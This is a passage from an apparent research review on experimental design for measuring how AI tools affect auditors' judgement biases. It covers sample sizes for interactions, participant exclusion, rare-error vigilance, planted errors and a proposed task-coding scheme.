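The main question is whether a tool changes the effect of the client's figure. This is an interaction, and measuring one requires far more people than measuring the tool's average effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, explains why. If N participants are split evenly and their answers have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of an average effect is 2σ/√N. An interaction compares two such effects, each based on half the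 participants, so its standard error is 4σ/√N.

If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, it is four times harder to distinguish from chance, so the sample has to be 4² = 16 times as large. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. A statistically significant result would, on average, exaggerate the interaction more than threefold. Larger interactions need fewer participants, and one twice the size of the average effect can be detected with the same sample as the average effect.

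In the worked example, anchoring produces a gap of £10 million without the tool and £6 million with it. If auditors' estimates vary with a standard deviation of £10 million, a study would need about 32 auditors for an 80% chance of detecting the original gap, and about 780 for the same chance of detecting the £4 million reduction. This agrees with a rule from Data Colada, a blog on research methods. If an effect disappears in the second condition, each group must be twice as large as in the original experiment, and if the effect falls by 70%, four times as large. Here it falls by only 40%, so each group must be about 12 times as large.

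Comparing the AI with a human specialist could require even more auditors. If the specialist's advice cut the gap to £8 million and the AI's cut it to £6 million, an experiment would need about 3,100 auditors to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By contrast, *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments* (2021) reports an experiment with 85 auditors in Switzerland, and the loan loss experiment analysed 170.

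Researchers would need fewer auditors if each one judged several cases. For example, each auditor could value four buildings, with a different combination of anchor and tool for each. Comparing each auditor's own estimates removes much of the variation between cautious and optimistic people. If the correlation between one auditor's estimates is 0.3, about 140 auditors could give the same precision as 780 who each value one building. However, auditors may guess the purpose of the experiment once they have seen the client's figure in some cases but not in others. Noticing an error in one case may also make them warier in the next.

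### Keep everyone in the analysis

In the loan loss experiment, the evidence for an interaction depended on removing participants who had misremembered the case. Removing participants in this way can make an effect appear where none exists.

Suppose each group contains 50 careful auditors, who propose an adjustment of £20 million, and 50 hurried ones, who propose £10 million. The source of the evidence has no effect, so both groups average £15 million. If a memory question then removes half the hurried auditors from one group and none from the other, the first group's average rises to £16.7 million while the other's stays at £15 million, a difference caused entirely by the removals.

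The distortion can be of any size and in either direction, according to *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021). Of the 75 experimental studies they reviewed from leading political science journals, 35 had removed people, or adjusted the results, because of something measured after the treatment. In accounting, simulations in *To be or not to be in the sample?* (Kotzian, Stoeber and colleagues, 2020) showed that removing people who fail such checks typically produces significant results where no effect exists.

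Adjusting for opinions measured after the treatment causes the same problem. For example, it affects the attempt to rule out doubts about the AI's expertise as an explanation for the loan loss result, because auditors rated that expertise after seeing the AI's evidence.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* recommends checking eligibility before assigning people to groups and keeping everyone assigned in the main analysis. Researchers can then separately report results that exclude people who failed a later attention check. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* sets out conditions under which exclusion is valid, but researchers would have to show that their experiment meets them.

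### When errors are rare

People behave differently when there is rarely anything to find. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed one, students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students made this worse, because each student was more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell. In an audit review, one person who spots an error can stop it without needing a majority. But a second reviewer will help less if long runs of correct work have made both reviewers less likely to suspect a problem.

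*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes how people become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare. In signal detection terms, their criterion changes. Reliable automation may have a similar effect. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

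Testing auditors directly with a tool that makes one mistake in 200 would take a long time, because each auditor would have to check about 200 outputs to meet a single error. A shorter test would give every auditor 40 contract summaries and plant the same error in the 36th. One group would see only correct summaries before that point, while the other would see ten with errors. If 50% of the first group and 70% of the second caught the error in the 36th, a study with about 90 auditors in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. However, seeing 35 correct summaries in an afternoon only weakly reproduces the experience of seeing correct answers for a year.

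### Measuring bias in real audits

A firm could plant known errors among its tool's genuine outputs and count how many its auditors catch. Epping and colleagues used a similar method on a platform where people label medical images for AI training. They mixed images with known answers into the real work and gave workers feedback on those images. Throughout, 20% of the real images showed cancerous cells. Workers missed fewer of these cancerous images when half the known-answer images showed cancerous cells than when only 20% did, so the mix of known answers changed the behaviour being measured.

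The same could happen in an audit. If a tool makes five mistakes in every 1,000 outputs and the firm plants another 50 among them, its auditors encounter 11 times as many errors as usual. They will probably be more alert and catch a larger share of the errors. The firm must also remove every planted error before the partner signs the opinion. Planting errors is hardest in complex estimates, where experts may disagree about what counts as wrong. A firm could still plant an input that is clearly wrong, such as a valuation from the wrong year.

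Override logs, which record every time an auditor changes a tool's answer, are cheaper and don't interfere with the audit. But if auditors change 2% of answers and the tool is wrong 2% of the time, they may have corrected every error, or they may have changed only correct answers and accepted all the wrong ones. The log would also miss auditors who adjust the tool's inputs until it gives the answer they want. The firm could ask a second team to redo a random sample of both accepted and changed answers. For a complex estimate, that team could be wrong too, especially if it sees the same figure from management.

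In a staggered rollout, researchers can compare offices that already have a tool with offices that will get it later. Law and Shen made a similar comparison, but the offices in their study chose when to hire AI staff, and the better-run ones may have hired first. To avoid this problem, *Human + AI in Accounting*, a registered field trial of generative AI, randomly assigns accountants from various firms to start using AI at different times. Its planned outcomes include the quality and timeliness of financial reports.

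Even if a firm introduced the tool on random dates, it would need a way to tell which audits had gone wrong. If it used serious restatements, a simple randomised comparison would need about 3,000 audits with the tool and 3,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one Law and Shen reported. It would need more if audits from the same office tended to have similar results. The comparison would also miss undiscovered errors and couldn't show which bias had changed.

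Inspection findings appear sooner than restatements but are hard to interpret. *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026) reports that EY's audit deficiency rate in US inspections fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. The firm credited a $1 billion investment that included AI, but also training and a shift of staff time towards the work that needs the most judgement. These changes happened together, so the figures don't isolate the AI's effect. A deficiency means inspectors found the auditor's evidence inadequate, so the accounts may still have been right. Inspectors can also miss a biased estimate.

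To find out whether auditors are losing skill, a firm could test them without the tool every six months. The experiments planned by Holmstrom and Peters instead test for an effect on the very next task. The firm could track accuracy by using test cases with agreed answers. It could also track anchoring by showing half the auditors a high figure from management and the other half a low one. But auditors may try harder in a test than on a client's file, and they may improve because they have taken similar tests before. A comparison group that never used the tool would show how much of any change came from practice at the tests, although few large firms will want to keep staff off their main software for years.

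A firm could also measure anchoring on live audits without knowing the right answers. It could decide at random whether an audit team sees the tool's independent estimate before or after management's figure. If the teams that see management's figure first make final estimates that are closer to it on average, the order has influenced them. Random assignment ensures that, across enough audits, the two groups have similar clients. The firm would learn how much the order matters but not which order gives more accurate estimates. The test would fail if auditors already knew management's figure from last year's file or an early meeting.

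### The coding scheme proposed in November 2026

A tool may reduce bias in one kind of work and increase it in another, so researchers need a consistent way to classify tasks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* proposes dividing a job into pieces and assigning each to one of four stages (gathering data, analysing it, reaching a judgement or communicating the result). It also labels each piece "information-intensive" if somebody can check it by tracing or recalculating the answer, or "evaluative" if it requires a choice between defensible assumptions. For example, extracting a loan balance is information-intensive, while deciding whether to believe management's forecast is evaluative.

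Describing each judgement separately is more useful than treating the loan loss allowance as a single task, because an auditor might rightly trust a tool to add up the loans but not to predict defaults. If an experiment recorded only the final allowance, researchers couldn't tell which of these judgements the tool had influenced.

Two people with accounting experience tested the scheme on 20 invented cases. They agreed in 19 cases on whether the case needed splitting, in all 20 on the stage, and in 18 on the demand. Some of this agreement could be due to chance, so the proposal also gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Among the 14 cases that both people treated as a single, codable piece of work, kappa was 1.00 for the stage and 0.75 for the demand.

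These figures are promising but overstate how well the scheme works, because they include cases where the coders agreed that the case was unclear. Only 12 of the 20 cases were classified by both coders as a single piece of work with one clear type of demand. For the other eight, the scheme did not settle whether the work was information-intensive or evaluative, the distinction that matters most for deciding what to give an AI. Some cases were deliberately ambiguous, so real audit work might be easier to classify. Two coders and 20 cases are also too few to show how well other accountants would agree.

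The proposal also includes a procedure for working with AI, in which auditors record their own estimate, see the AI's answer with links to its sources, answer questions about where they disagree with it, and then explain their conclusion. These records would supply the first estimate, the advice and the final estimate needed to calculate the weight of advice. But a complete record can still contain an unsupported conclusion, and a software check of the records accepted a claim that had been deliberately paired with a mismatched source.

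Nobody has yet tested whether the procedure improves accountants' judgement. The proposal outlines a trial with four groups: no AI, AI advice alone, advice with compulsory checking questions, and advice with the questions and an option to challenge the AI. In its illustrative plan, each group has 225 people who work through three cases. If the questions and the option to challenge each improved accuracy by a fifth of a standard deviation, the trial would have about a 66% chance of detecting both improvements.

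That trial could show whether the checking questions are worth the time they take, but not whether they reduce anchoring. Everyone would see the same client figures, so there would be no high and low anchors to compare. Showing half of each group a higher figure from management would provide that comparison. The quality of the AI's advice would also not vary at random, so a group that became more accurate might have learned to recognise bad advice or simply changed how much it relied on all advice. Randomly making some of the advice wrong would allow the trial to distinguish between the two.
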